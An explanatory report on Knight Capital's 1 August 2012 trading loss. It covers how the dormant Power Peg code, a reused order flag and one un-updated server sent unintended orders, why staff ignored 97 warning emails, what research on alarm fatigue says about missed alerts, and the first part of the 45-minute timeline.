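# Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss and the limits of human review

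## What was Knight Capital, and how did its computers send orders to the market?

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market after a faulty software update. Its staff took about 45 minutes to stop them. Knight first announced a loss of $440 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, later put the loss at more than $460 million in the order that closed its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

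That order is the main source for what happened inside Knight. The firm agreed to it in a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

### A firm between small investors and the exchanges

Knight was a broker-dealer, a firm registered to trade securities for customers and for itself. Private investors need such a firm because only broker-dealers can be members of a US stock exchange. Someone who wants to buy shares gives the order to a retail broker, which can either send it to an exchange or pass it to another broker-dealer. Many retail brokers passed orders to Knight. Knight's chairman and chief executive, Thomas Joyce, named Fidelity, TD Ameritrade, E*Trade, Vanguard and Wells Fargo among its clients in *Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce* (2012), which he submitted to a congressional subcommittee six weeks before the accident.

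Much of Knight's business was market making. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. The buying price is called the bid, the selling price is the ask (or offer), and the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread. Joyce's testimony gives the example of an invented stock called ABCD. Its best bid is $10.00 and its best ask is $10.01, each for only 100 shares, so anyone who wants to trade more has to accept a worse price for the rest.

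The spread here is one cent. A customer who sends this market an order to buy 400 shares at once gets the cheapest offers first: 100 shares at $10.01, 100 at $10.03 and 200 at $10.05, for an average of $10.035. A market maker could instead sell the customer all 400 at $10.01, or a tenth of a cent below that. Joyce was arguing against a proposed rule that would have pushed such orders onto exchanges, and an example with so few shares on offer suits his case. But it does show that a market maker sells the ability to trade the whole amount immediately at about the quoted price.

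The market maker takes on risk in exchange. If it owns shares, it has a long position and loses money when the price falls. If it has sold shares it does not own, usually by borrowing them, it has a short position and loses money when the price rises, because it must buy the shares back. Knight held both kinds of position all the time. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K* for 2011, its annual report to the SEC, lists holdings of $2.02 billion long and $1.69 billion short at the end of that year, mostly in shares. Its gross position (the sum of the two) was therefore $3.71 billion, and its net position (the difference) was $0.33 billion. Knight estimated that a 10% fall in prices would cost it only $33 million, since gains on the short side would offset most of the losses on the long side as long as prices on the two sides moved together.

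Retail brokers sent their orders to Knight because it paid them for the orders, a practice called payment for order flow, and guaranteed their customers a slightly better price than the exchange's, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*. The quarterly figures in Knight's annual report add up to about $85 million of these payments in 2011, up from about $38 million in 2010.

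Firms like Knight paid brokers for small investors' orders, even though they also gave those investors better prices than the ones quoted. Fortune reported that some critics suspected the firms of regarding these orders as "dumb flow", easier to trade against than the orders of professionals. Joyce pointed out that in 2011 market makers as a group had improved on quoted prices for investors by more than $300 million. Both accounts can be true, because a small investor seldom knows something about the stock that the market maker doesn't. The trade is therefore relatively safe for the market maker, which can afford to give part of its gain to the broker and the customer.

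The exchanges were losing business to this arrangement. Fortune reported that about a third of trades in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) took place elsewhere by 2012, up from about 15% of all trades in 2009. The NYSE responded with the Retail Liquidity Program (RLP), a trading programme for small investors' orders, which opened on 1 August 2012. Joyce had urged the SEC to study the idea much more carefully before approving it. After the SEC approved it, Knight changed its software so that its customers could take part, and this was the update that went wrong.

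Knight's trading made up about 10% of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012, according to the SEC. Joyce said the firm handled about 4 million trades a day, worth over $24 billion, and covered some 19,000 securities. Its staff was fairly small, with 1,423 full-time employees at the end of 2011, and automated models did the vast majority of its market making.

### One order for 1,000 shares

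Suppose a customer asks a retail broker to buy 1,000 shares of ABCD. The share counts in this example are invented, but the systems are those described in the SEC's order. The broker sends the order to Knight, where a customer interface receives it and passes it to the order management system. If another system then fills the order from Knight's own holdings, as in Joyce's example, the order never leaves the firm.

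If Knight doesn't fill the 1,000-share order internally, the order can go to SMARS, the firm's automated router. SMARS accounted for about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares, which works out to roughly a tenth of Knight's total. There may be no single venue with 1,000 shares on offer at a good price, so SMARS splits the original order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders. It might send, for example, 400 shares to the NYSE, 350 to Nasdaq and 250 to a third venue.

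Each venue reports its executions (completed trades) to Knight. The NYSE and Nasdaq orders fill completely, but the third venue has only 100 shares left because another trader bought the rest first. Knight now has 850 shares, so SMARS sends a fourth child order for the remaining 150 to another venue. When that order fills, the parent order is complete and SMARS has to stop sending child orders. Knight reports the purchase to the retail broker, and the customer sees 1,000 shares in the account, probably less than a second after placing the order.

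The fourth child order, for 150 shares, is correct if 850 shares have already been bought but a mistake if the count is really 1,000. The exchange cannot tell the difference, because in either case it receives the same valid order from a member firm. Only Knight had both the order and the count. On 1 August, one part of its systems registered that the parent orders were full, but SMARS never received that information and kept sending child orders for them.

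When Knight's systems could not match an execution to the unfilled part of any parent order, the resulting position went into a holding account called the 33 Account, which also held several other types of position. A person looking at the account's total could see that it was growing, but not why.

### Where people could intervene

People might have supervised the 1,000-share order at three points. A trader could review and approve each child order before it was sent, which would allow them to prevent a bad order. A risk manager could watch the completed trades accumulate and step in if the total looked wrong, but could stop only the orders that had not yet gone out. An auditor could go through the records a day or a year later, but could only change how the firm runs the system in future. When a system acts without approval while people watch, intervene or audit afterwards, the arrangement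 is usually called human-on-the-loop oversight.

By 2012, it was impractical for people to approve each order at a business like Knight's. If a person took ten seconds to check each of its 4 million daily trades, the checks would take 40 million seconds. Finishing them within a trading day of six and a half hours would require about 1,700 people doing nothing else, and the firm had 1,423 employees. This estimate counts one decision per trade and leaves out the orders a router sends that never fill.

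Hiring more people would not have helped much either, because each check would still have taken too long. Knight measured its response times in milliseconds. Joyce said the industry's average time for executing a retail investor's order at the market price had fallen from nearly 12 seconds in 2004 to under one second. A ten-second check would have wiped out most of that improvement, and the $10.01 offer might well have gone by the time the checker clicked "yes". Retail brokers must seek the best execution for their customers, and they could have sent their orders to Knight's competitors instead. People at Knight could still decide which software to run and with what settings, but after that they could supervise it only by watching or auditing the results.

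The older arrangement, in which people entered orders by hand, also carried risks. In December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at one yen. The SEC cites this error as an example in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the proposal for what became the market access rule. According to the SEC, an automatic check that rejected prices with no reasonable relation to the quoted price would have kept the order from reaching the market.

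A check of this type is a pre-trade control. Before an order reaches the market, software compares it with preset limits on price, size or the firm's total exposure, and blocks it if it breaks one. The software can keep up with the router. People still exercise judgement beforehand, when they choose the limits.

Knight had pre-trade controls against erroneous orders in its customer interface, order management system and internal execution system, but orders passed through these before reaching SMARS. SMARS also limited the price on a parent order to buy, and therefore on its child orders, to at most 9.5% above the best offer when it received the parent. If ABCD was on offer at $10.01, the cap was about $10.96. An equivalent floor applied to sales. A cap like this would catch a mispriced order such as Mizuho's one-yen order, but it would not stop a router from repeatedly sending the right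 order at a reasonable price.

Post-trade monitoring can inform people about an order but can't block it, because the order has already been executed. In its annual report for 2011, Knight Capital Group told investors that senior management and an independent risk function monitored transactions, positions, profits and losses "on a real-time basis". The SEC found that Knight's main tool for this, called PMON, displayed positions after execution, relied entirely on people to notice a problem, and had no link to order entry that could have stopped orders automatically.

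*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the November 2010 release in which the SEC adopted the market access rule, describes a hypothetical algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to detect the problem, 120,000 orders worth $720 million have gone out, which works out to $6 million for every second of delay. The example illustrates scale and does not estimate likely losses, because the SEC picked a very fast rate and an order sent is not yet a completed trade. But two minutes is not slow for a person who has to notice an odd number and decide that it is a real fault.

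Detecting a problem isn't enough to stop it either. The SEC's proposal also cites Southwest Securities, a US broker-dealer that in 2009 let a smaller broker trade through it. The smaller broker far exceeded its credit limit. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but the trading continued until the day's end, and Southwest announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million as a result. Southwest had hours to respond but lacked controls that would have let it stop the trading in time.

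The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires any broker-dealer with direct access to a market to have several layers of control. Automated controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be erroneous. Surveillance staff must receive reports of executions immediately. The firm must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify it. The SEC wrote that it considered controls applied only after the trade inadequate for the risk.

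The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. But at the point where child orders left SMARS for the exchanges, the firm had no control that compared them with the parent orders that had come in.

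## How did code unused since 2003 come to send live orders?

The unintended orders came from Power Peg, an order-handling function in SMARS that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight left the code on its servers and unknowingly broke part of it in 2005. In 2012, Knight reused the setting that turned Power Peg on to activate new software, but a technician failed to install that software on one of the eight servers. On 1 August, orders intended for the new software started the broken function on that server.

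### How Power Peg lost its counter

Power Peg took a parent order and sent child orders to fill it. As the child orders executed, a counter added up the shares, and when the total reached the size of the parent order, Power Peg stopped. What started it was a flag, a yes/no field in the order. Knight's code is not public, but going by the SEC's description, the original loop worked roughly like this:

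```
power_peg(parent):
    filled = 0
    while filled < parent.quantity:
        child = send_child_order(parent)
        filled = filled + child.executed_shares
```

The computer repeats the `while` test before every child order and sends it only if the shares filled so far are fewer than the shares ordered. The last line counts the filled shares.

When Knight stopped using Power Peg, it left the code on its production servers, the machines that handle live orders. An order with the flag set to "yes" could still start the code.

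In 2005, Knight wanted the counter for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the SMARS code. The SEC found that this inadvertently disabled the counter in Power Peg. It did not spell out how, but one possibility is that the count now ran only once, before the loop began:

```
filled = count_executed_shares(parent)   # runs earlier, and only once

power_peg(parent):
    while filled < parent.quantity:
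        send_child_order(parent)
```

No child order has gone out at that point, so `filled` is 0, and nothing inside the loop changes it. The test is therefore always true, and the loop never ends. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, though running a single order through it would probably have exposed the fault.

In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw criticised the SEC for not discussing why Knight moved the counter, since engineers rarely do such work without a reason. The SEC's order later mentions the other application, but doesn't identify it or explain why Knight's engineers thought the move was safe.

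### The 2012 update

The NYSE's RLP let trading firms place a new kind of order, a hidden offer at least a tenth of a cent better than the best price on the exchange (SEC, 2012). The NYSE would announce that such an offer existed, but not its price or size. A broker-dealer could then send in a retail order, which had to come from a person, not an algorithm. For example, if the best offer for a stock was $10.01, a small investor might get it for $10.009.

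The exchange would execute a retail order immediately or cancel it. If the hidden offers did not fill the whole order, the sender could choose whether the exchange cancelled the rest, tried to fill it from its ordinary orders, or tried those and other markets too.

Fortune guessed at the time that Knight's update was an attempt to get around the NYSE's system, but the SEC's order does not support this. The new SMARS code used the old Power Peg flag. Knight intended to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that "yes" would start the RLP code instead. In outline:

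```
route(parent):
    if parent.flag == "yes":
        rlp(parent)          # the old software has power_peg(parent) here
    else:
        usual_routing(parent)

rlp(parent):
    filled = 0
    while filled < parent.quantity:
        child = send_child_order(parent)
        filled = filled + child.executed_shares
```

This works on any server that has the new software. On a server with the old software, the same "yes" still starts Power Peg.

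The SEC did not explain why Knight reused a flag instead of creating a new one. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account based partly on what former insiders said, the order format had no room for another flag. It also says engineers deleted Power Peg's automated tests in 2005 because the tests had begun to fail. Both details are plausible, but the author acknowledges that the story is second- or third-hand, and some of it conflicts with better sources. For example, it says Knight had ten SMARS servers rather than eight, and it describes the RLP as Knight's own line of business.

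Knight began installing the new code on Friday 27 July, on a few servers at a time over successive days. Engineers often install software in stages so that a fault shows up on a few machines before it can affect the rest. Staging could not have helped much here, because the NYSE programme had not opened yet and customers presumably had no reason to send orders for it. The old software on the missed server would have kept handling other orders normally.

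The SEC found that one of Knight's technicians did not copy the new code to the eighth server, and that nobody at the firm noticed. Knight did not have a second technician review the installation. It had no written procedures for developing or installing code on SMARS, although other groups at the firm had them for their own systems. The SEC later said a simple double-check could have caught the missed server.

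*The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a more sympathetic version, in which the technician's script failed to connect to one server, continued with the others and reported success. The SEC's finding neither confirms this nor rules it out. If it is true, the technician had good reason to believe the job was finished, and a second person relying on the same report would have believed it too. Catching the failure would have required checking the software on each server.

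Allspaw argued on his blog, Kitchen Soap, that the missing review doesn't explain what happened. He wrote that the SEC had compared Knight's conduct with its rules, which is a regulator's job but reveals little about why people acted as they did, and that a review doesn't guarantee safety anyway. He is right that the order contains little about people's reasons. But other parts of Knight already used written procedures, so the SEC did not invent the idea in hindsight.

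### One 500-share order on two servers

Suppose a flagged order to buy 500 shares of ABCD arrives on 1 August, and each child order buys 100 shares. The table shows how an updated server and the eighth server, which was not updated, would handle the order.

| Child orders executed | Shares bought | `filled` on an updated server | `filled` on the eighth server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, send another | 0, send another |
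| 1 | 100 | 100, send another | 0, send another |
| 4 | 400 | 400, send another | 0, send another |
| 5 | 500 | 500, stop | 0, send another |
| 6 | 600 | – | 0, send another |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | – | 0, send another |

On the updated server, the flag starts the RLP code. After the fifth child order, `filled` reaches 500 and the loop ends. On the eighth server, the flag starts Power Peg. Its first five child orders also buy the customer's 500 shares, but its counter is still 0, so it keeps sending orders, and from the sixth on, Knight is buying shares that no customer ordered.

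The real numbers were much larger. Power Peg processed 212 parent orders on 1 August, which led to over 4 million executions for more than 397 million shares. That averages about 19,000 executions and 1.9 million shares per parent order, or roughly 100 shares per execution. The press release announcing the settlement (SEC, 2013) gives the 4 million figure as *orders*, but the SEC's order against Knight, which is the better source, gives it as executions and puts the number of orders only at "millions".

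The old code sent child orders in a loop without a working counter, so the number of orders depended on how fast the loop ran and how long it took someone to stop it. Bloomberg News, citing two unnamed people, reported in August 2012 that old software had been reactivated and had multiplied trades by one thousand. The report was right about the reactivation, but the SEC described no fixed multiplier.

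### Why one mistake was not enough

The accident required three conditions at once: Power Peg was still on a server, the new orders used its flag, and that server had missed the update. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the flag could not have started it on the eighth server. The server might have rejected the RLP orders or routed them as usual, which could have annoyed some customers but would not have set off this loop.

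If Knight had used a new flag, the old software would not have linked it to Power Peg. Power Peg would have been gone from every server by 1 August if the technician had updated all eight.

The SEC did not test these alternatives, so they are inferred from how the code worked. What happened later that day supports them. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, and flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

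The broken counter also contributed to the loss. If it had worked, Power Peg would have stopped after 500 shares in the example above, and Knight might not have found the missed server for days, if ever.

This combination was hard for a reviewer to spot. Someone who read only the new RLP code could have found it correct, because it did work on seven servers. The Power Peg code had been on the servers, unused, for nine years, and its counter had been broken for seven years, apparently without causing trouble. To see the danger, a reviewer had to know what the flag used to do, that Power Peg's counter no longer worked, and which software was on each server.

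### Was Power Peg a test program?

Many accounts describe Power Peg as a test program that lost money by design. The idea probably goes back to Nanex, a firm that analyses trading data. In an August 2012 post that TraderPlanet reproduced, Nanex wrote that it believed Knight had accidentally released the software it used to test its market-making programs. Nanex's evidence came from outside Knight. International Business Times reported that Nanex saw rapid pairs of trades in shares of the electricity company Exelon, with each pair losing about 15 cents a share.

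The Register (2012) described the pattern as repeatedly buying at the ask and selling at the bid, and called the episode an "ill-fated test run". A more recent teaching case from Digital AI Finance states as fact that Knight wrote Power Peg as an internal testing function to trade this way.

No primary source confirms the claim. The SEC said that Knight had used Power Peg and that it counted shares towards a parent order, but not what it was for. The New York Times's early report on the loss, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012), attributed the problem to newly installed trading software and mentioned neither Power Peg nor a test program. Later that month, Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* quoted the Wall Street Journal as saying that an "older trading system" had gone live.

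*The Knight Capital Disaster* instead describes Power Peg as a tool for market makers who traded by hand. In this account, it kept an order open at a chosen price and renewed the order each time it filled, until the total reached a preset limit. That would explain the name, since to peg a price is to hold it in place, but this account is no better documented than the test-program story.

Knight's positions also fit poorly with a program that just bought and sold the same shares. Such a program would lose the spread on every pair of trades but end up with almost no position. Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, so in many stocks it must have bought far more than it sold, or the reverse.

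The pattern that Nanex saw may have a simpler explanation. The 212 parent orders covered only 154 stocks, so some stocks had more than one. If Power Peg received both a buy order and a sell order for Exelon, one loop would have kept buying at the ask while the other kept selling at the bid. This is a guess, because the SEC did not publish the individual orders.

### How much did the deadline matter?

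The SEC approved the RLP on 3 July 2012, 29 days before it opened. The New York Times reported in *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* that Knight had pushed to be ready on the first day to keep its customers, according to people briefed on the matter. Knight had been changing its code for several weeks. At least two competitors said they had chosen not to write new software for the launch, and a head of equity trading at another firm called the rollout "incredibly quick".

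These competitors spoke anonymously after Knight's loss, while its customers were taking their business elsewhere, so they had reasons to present themselves as more careful than Knight. Their account may still be accurate, but they could see Knight's preparations only from outside.

*In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) cites critics who partly blamed the exchange and the regulator. By early August that year, the NYSE had changed its trading rules 35 times and Nasdaq had changed its rules 93 times. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, said that exchanges usually start a new trading platform with a few test stocks, whereas the NYSE had opened the RLP for all stocks at once.

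NYSE officials replied that the details had been public since October 2011, that Knight and other firms had successfully tested the system earlier in 2012, and that the exchange had told firms to begin with a few specific stocks. That instruction is hard to reconcile with flagged orders in 154 stocks. Perhaps Knight did not follow it, or perhaps the flag marked every eligible order, whether or not Knight meant to send it to the programme.

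Knight knew about the plan well before July. The SEC's *Comments on NYSE Rulemaking* lists a meeting with Knight's representatives on 29 November 2011 and a comment letter from its general counsel. But Knight couldn't be sure the plan would go ahead. In February 2012, the SEC opened proceedings on whether to reject it, so any firm that wrote its software early might have wasted the work. Computerwoche's *Software Testing Lessons Learned From Knight Capital Fiasco* describes firms scrambling to write code after the plan was approved, but it dates the approval to early June, a month too early.

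The launch date could also have been later. The SEC's February notice (2012) gave the NYSE up to 90 days after approval to start, which works out to 1 October. Knight could also have joined after the first day, as some of its rivals apparently planned to. Gandel noted that those rivals did not seem to have had similar problems, but if some of them had installed no new software, this is weak evidence that the schedule was safe.

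The SEC's order attributes the failure to missing controls and procedures. It does not find that haste caused the accident, and it mentions the launch only as the reason for the software change. Time pressure may have made it more likely that someone would reuse a flag or overlook a server in July 2012, but it cannot explain why Power Peg was still there or why its counter had been broken since 2005. Nor does it explain the missing check, because Knight had no written procedure for a hurried technician to skip when installing SMARS code.

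## Why did nobody act on the 97 emails sent before the market opened?

Knight had one more chance to find the missed server. Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error in SMARS, but nobody acted on them. According to the SEC, Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

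The SEC's order calls the emails "BNET rejects" without explaining the name. The emails mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". They concerned orders that were eligible for the RLP but intended for pre-market trading, not the 212 orders that later caused the unintended trades. The failed installation caused both the emails and the unintended trades. The SEC's press release leaves out this distinction and the words "Power Peg disabled", so someone who read only the release might think the emails were about the 212 orders.

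### Was there enough time?

The 97 emails went out between 8:01 and 9:30, an average of one every 55 seconds. The SEC did not publish the time of each message, so they may have arrived in bursts. Even so, a person who spent ten seconds on each could have read them all in about 16 minutes. Speed became an obstacle to human review only after the open, when SMARS averaged roughly 1,500 executions a second (4 million in 45 minutes).

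There was probably also time to fix the fault. Someone who suspected a bad installation would have had about 11 minutes to check the software on each of the eight SMARS servers. Knight could also have shut down any server it hadn't checked by 9:30, or stayed out of the RLP for a day. The SEC did not say how long such a check would have taken, but the fix involved copying the new code to one server, which Knight's technicians had just done on the other seven.

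### What could a reader have inferred?

The SEC quotes only three words of the error message, "Power Peg disabled", so any account of how staff would have understood it is inference. The wording is odd for a warning. Some recipients may never have heard of Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Others may have recognised the name and found the message reassuring, because an obsolete function was supposed to be disabled.

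A more suspicious reader might have wondered why the emails mentioned Power Peg. But only someone who also knew that RLP orders now carried the old Power Peg flag could have worked out that at least one server was still treating the flag in the old way. The engineers who wrote the update presumably knew that the flag had been reused, but the SEC did not say whether they received the emails or whether the emails identified the server.

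The wording was also misleading, since Power Peg did run on the eighth server after 9:30. The SEC did not explain why Knight's systems reported the function as disabled before the open and then ran it. A setting may have blocked it only in pre-market trading. In that case, a reader who took the message literally would not have known that the block would end when the market opened.

Reading the emails could even have led to a worse outcome. When an error appears on the first morning of a new release, people tend to suspect the new software and often go back to the old version. Knight's staff did this after the market opened. If they had done it at 8:30, all eight servers would have been ready to run Power Peg at the open.

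### What makes a message an alert?

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter by the engineers who keep the company's services running, defines an alert as a notification that a human is intended to read, so a message sent to people is not necessarily an alert. The chapter distinguishes between pages, which interrupt someone immediately; tickets, which go into a work queue; and email alerts. The US aviation regulator's rule for cockpit alerts, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), is stricter. It requires an alert to give the crew enough information to identify the abnormal condition and decide what to do. It also requires alerts to follow a ranking by urgency, in which a "warning" is for a condition that needs immediate awareness and an immediate response.

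For a firm like Knight, these requirements mean an alert needs a named owner, a severity, a threshold and a required action. The table compares Knight's emails with an invented alert for the same error.

| Feature | Knight's BNET rejects | An invented alert |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A group of staff, with no known duty to respond | The SMARS engineer on duty |
| Severity | None reported | Urgent, resolve before 9:30 |
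| Threshold | None reported | One order that calls Power Peg |
| Required action | None reported | Take the server out of service and check its software |

The main reason may have been that no one person was responsible for the emails. When an email goes to a whole group, each person can assume a colleague is dealing with it, and nobody has to confirm they have read it. Knight's staff may have paid the emails even less attention than this suggests, because they did not generally read them.

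Allspaw asked on Kitchen Soap whether it mattered that there were 97 emails, and whether the SEC's paragraph would read differently if there had been one, or 10,000. The answer depends on the error. For ordinary rejected orders, the total matters only relative to a normal day, and the SEC did not say how many BNET rejects Knight usually received. Ninety-seven should have stood out if a typical morning brought five, but not if it brought 2,000. For Power Peg errors, the normal number was presumably zero, so the first email was as informative as the next 96.

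The FAA's standard also requires a cockpit alert to disappear when the condition that triggered it ends. Knight's emails stayed in the inbox, so someone who opened one at 9:15 could not have told from that email alone whether the problem still existed.

### Could Knight have designed the right alert in advance?

The alert in the table is easy to write in hindsight. An engineer who worried in July 2012 that an order might call Power Peg would sensibly have made sure the code was gone, rather than build an alarm for it. Google's guidance might also have discouraged such an alarm, because the unintended trades had not begun at 8:30. That guidance is never to trigger an alert just because "something seems a bit weird", and to concentrate on failures that users can already see, except when a cause is very definite and about to do harm.

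Knight could have used a more general rule that did not require anyone to think of Power Peg. For example, on the first morning after a software change, Knight could have sent any type of error that SMARS had not produced in the previous week directly to the person who installed the change. This rule would probably have caught the first BNET reject, but it would also have produced false alarms, and the engineer receiving them would have needed the time and authority to investigate. The SEC thought that including the emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the event, but it did not address the false alarms or the work of investigating them.

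At Knight, an instruction to read every BNET reject would leave the messages as vague as before and still without an owner. Such a remedy is tempting because people tend to pick a human action as the thing that could have been different, and then look for a way to correct it. In experiments that Morris, Moore and Sim report in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, many participants who had completed an "if only" thought about an accident then chose remedies aimed at human error, even in a setting where such remedies were not otherwise appealing.

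### Why people miss alarms

Research on automation gives several reasons to doubt that such an instruction would have worked for long. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) noted that once a machine controls an industrial plant, one of the jobs left to people is watching for rare faults. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Knight's pre-open window was about three times as long.

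Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm with a sound signal has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm system itself fails. She accepted that people might need "alarms on alarms" but warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse them. She also argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The eighth server did not fail obviously, and before the open the known sign of its fault was a series of emails of a kind staff did not usually read.

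The vigilance experiments tested people whose job was to watch, and there is no evidence that anyone at Knight had the job of watching for BNET rejects, so the experiments are not a close match. Bainbridge's work is therefore more useful for judging possible remedies than for explaining what happened. If Knight had assigned someone to watch the inbox every morning, that person's attention would probably have faded after a few uneventful weeks.

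Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people monitor automation less well when manual tasks compete for their attention. This affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate the problem. They also described automation bias, in which people rely too much on an imperfect automated aid. This can lead to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid did not point it out. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias. Knight's staff were preparing for the market to open on the first day of a new programme, so they probably had many competing tasks. If no proper alarm had gone off, they may have taken the silence to mean that the installation had worked.

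Hospitals provide much of the recent evidence on what happens when alarms are frequent. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, a study of two intensive care units, observers counted 723 audible alarms during 43 half-hour sessions in 2022 and 2024, or one every 107 seconds. Knight's emails arrived about twice as often on average. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites earlier research in which more than 80% of alarms needed no clinical response. Nurses who hear such alarms all day can become desensitised, a condition known as alarm fatigue. In one survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

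People don't always ignore alarms deliberately. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* argues that the greater danger is "conditioned inattention", in which staff have heard so many harmless alarms that they assume the next is harmless too. People can also dismiss a warning right in front of them, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022. Conditioned inattention seems closer to Knight's case, but only if Knight's staff had once read the BNET reject emails and learned that they didn't matter.

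Software engineers face much larger numbers of alerts. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a large internet company with more than 200 systems that generate alerts. Over 70% of these systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, more than 180 times the rate of Knight's 97 emails in 89 minutes. The paper attributes many of these alerts to poorly written rules, including rules by different engineers that reported the same problem. Its figures come from one company, and it proposes a system for managing alerts, which gave the researchers a reason to emphasise the problem. Still, Knight's emails were few by comparison. If its staff were overloaded, the cause was probably the rest of their messages, and the SEC did not say how many of those there were.

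The Google engineers responsible for Bigtable, one of the company's data storage systems, once received so many email alerts and pages that they often missed the problems that affected users. They disabled the email alerts and temporarily relaxed the performance target that triggered the pages, which gave them time to repair the underlying faults. Knight, by contrast, kept sending emails that its staff did not generally read. This took little effort and may have left useful records, but it also meant that the firm could send a warning that nobody read.

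### Why the recipients' reasons remain unknown

None of this research can establish why Knight's staff did not act. They may have been tired of false alarms, may have filtered the emails into a folder years earlier, or may never have known that the messages could matter. The SEC wrote that staff "generally" did not review them, so someone may have read one that morning and not understood it.

*A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) faced a similar problem with automated warnings about software flaws. It classified a warning as non-actionable if developers repeatedly left it unaddressed, but acknowledged that some of them might not have known it existed. It argued that this made little difference for its purposes, because a warning that developers never see is as ineffective as one they reject. Knight's emails were likewise ineffective on the morning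 of 1 August, whether staff missed them or dismissed them. But the reason matters for preventing a repeat, because reducing the number of alerts helps someone who is overwhelmed but not someone who never opens the folder.

Interviews could help tell these explanations apart. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an intensive care nurse said that if the same alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been there for several days, they would just press the button to silence it. No recipient of Knight's emails appears to have publicly given a similar account. Soon after the accident, WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* reported that the firm was not discussing specifics and that Joyce had called the fault "a big bug". The SEC's order, as Kitchen Soap pointed out, does not explain why Knight sent these messages by email, who was on the distribution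 list or how its systems generated them.

The emails could still have helped after 9:30, when staff knew something was wrong and were looking for the source. They contained the names of the router and the function that was sending the orders. The SEC found that nobody used them to diagnose the problem.

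## Why did it take 45 minutes to stop the orders?

Knight's senior staff saw unexplained positions building up when the market opened at 9:30, and the NYSE was calling the firm by about 9:35. Most of the 45 minutes therefore passed after people knew something was wrong. SMARS stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the fault, and one of their attempted repairs made the problem worse.

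No public document gives a minute-by-minute account. The SEC's order gives few times after the market opened, and Allspaw complained on his blog, Kitchen Soap, that it covers only failures, so nobody outside Knight knows what its staff did well while diagnosing the problem. He also pointed out that electronic trading had no equivalent of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents separately from the regulator. The rest of the timeline comes mainly from press reports in August 2012, many of which relied on unnamed sources.

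### Who noticed, and when

People outside Knight could see the problem almost immediately. Starting at 9:30, Nanex's monitoring alarms went off for hundreds of stocks, and it found several with more than 100 trades a second. Within minutes Goodyear had risen more than 10% and Manitowoc 14%, while Level 3 had fallen 15%, according to Bloomberg data in HPPR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the same round-up, said traders suspected an algorithm of duplicating trades by accident, which was nearly right.

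The table combines the SEC's findings with the Wall Street Journal story quoted on Slashdot and a New York Times report by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. The Times report compared that morning's trading volume with the average of the previous seven days.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30 | Senior staff at Knight see a large volume of positions building up |
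| First minute | Trading volume in all stocks is 12% above the recent average |
| Third minute | Volume is 116% above the average |
| About 9:35 | NYSE floor officials call Knight about odd price swings in dozens of stocks |
| Unknown | Knight removes the new code from seven servers |
| 9:58 | Volume peaks at six times the average |
| About 10:15 | The orders have stopped, and volume is nearly normal |

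The volume figures don't prove that SMARS sped up between 9:30 and 9:58. The first minutes of trading are usually among the busiest of the day, so the same number of extra trades raises volume by a smaller percentage at 9:30 than half an hour later.

The NYSE's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, also said that the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that some Knight employees sent alarmed messages to their managers at about the same time.

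Volatility triggered automatic trading pauses in only five stocks, according to Daily Maverick (2012). The SEC later found 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. If the count of five is complete, at least 32 of these stocks traded without a pause.

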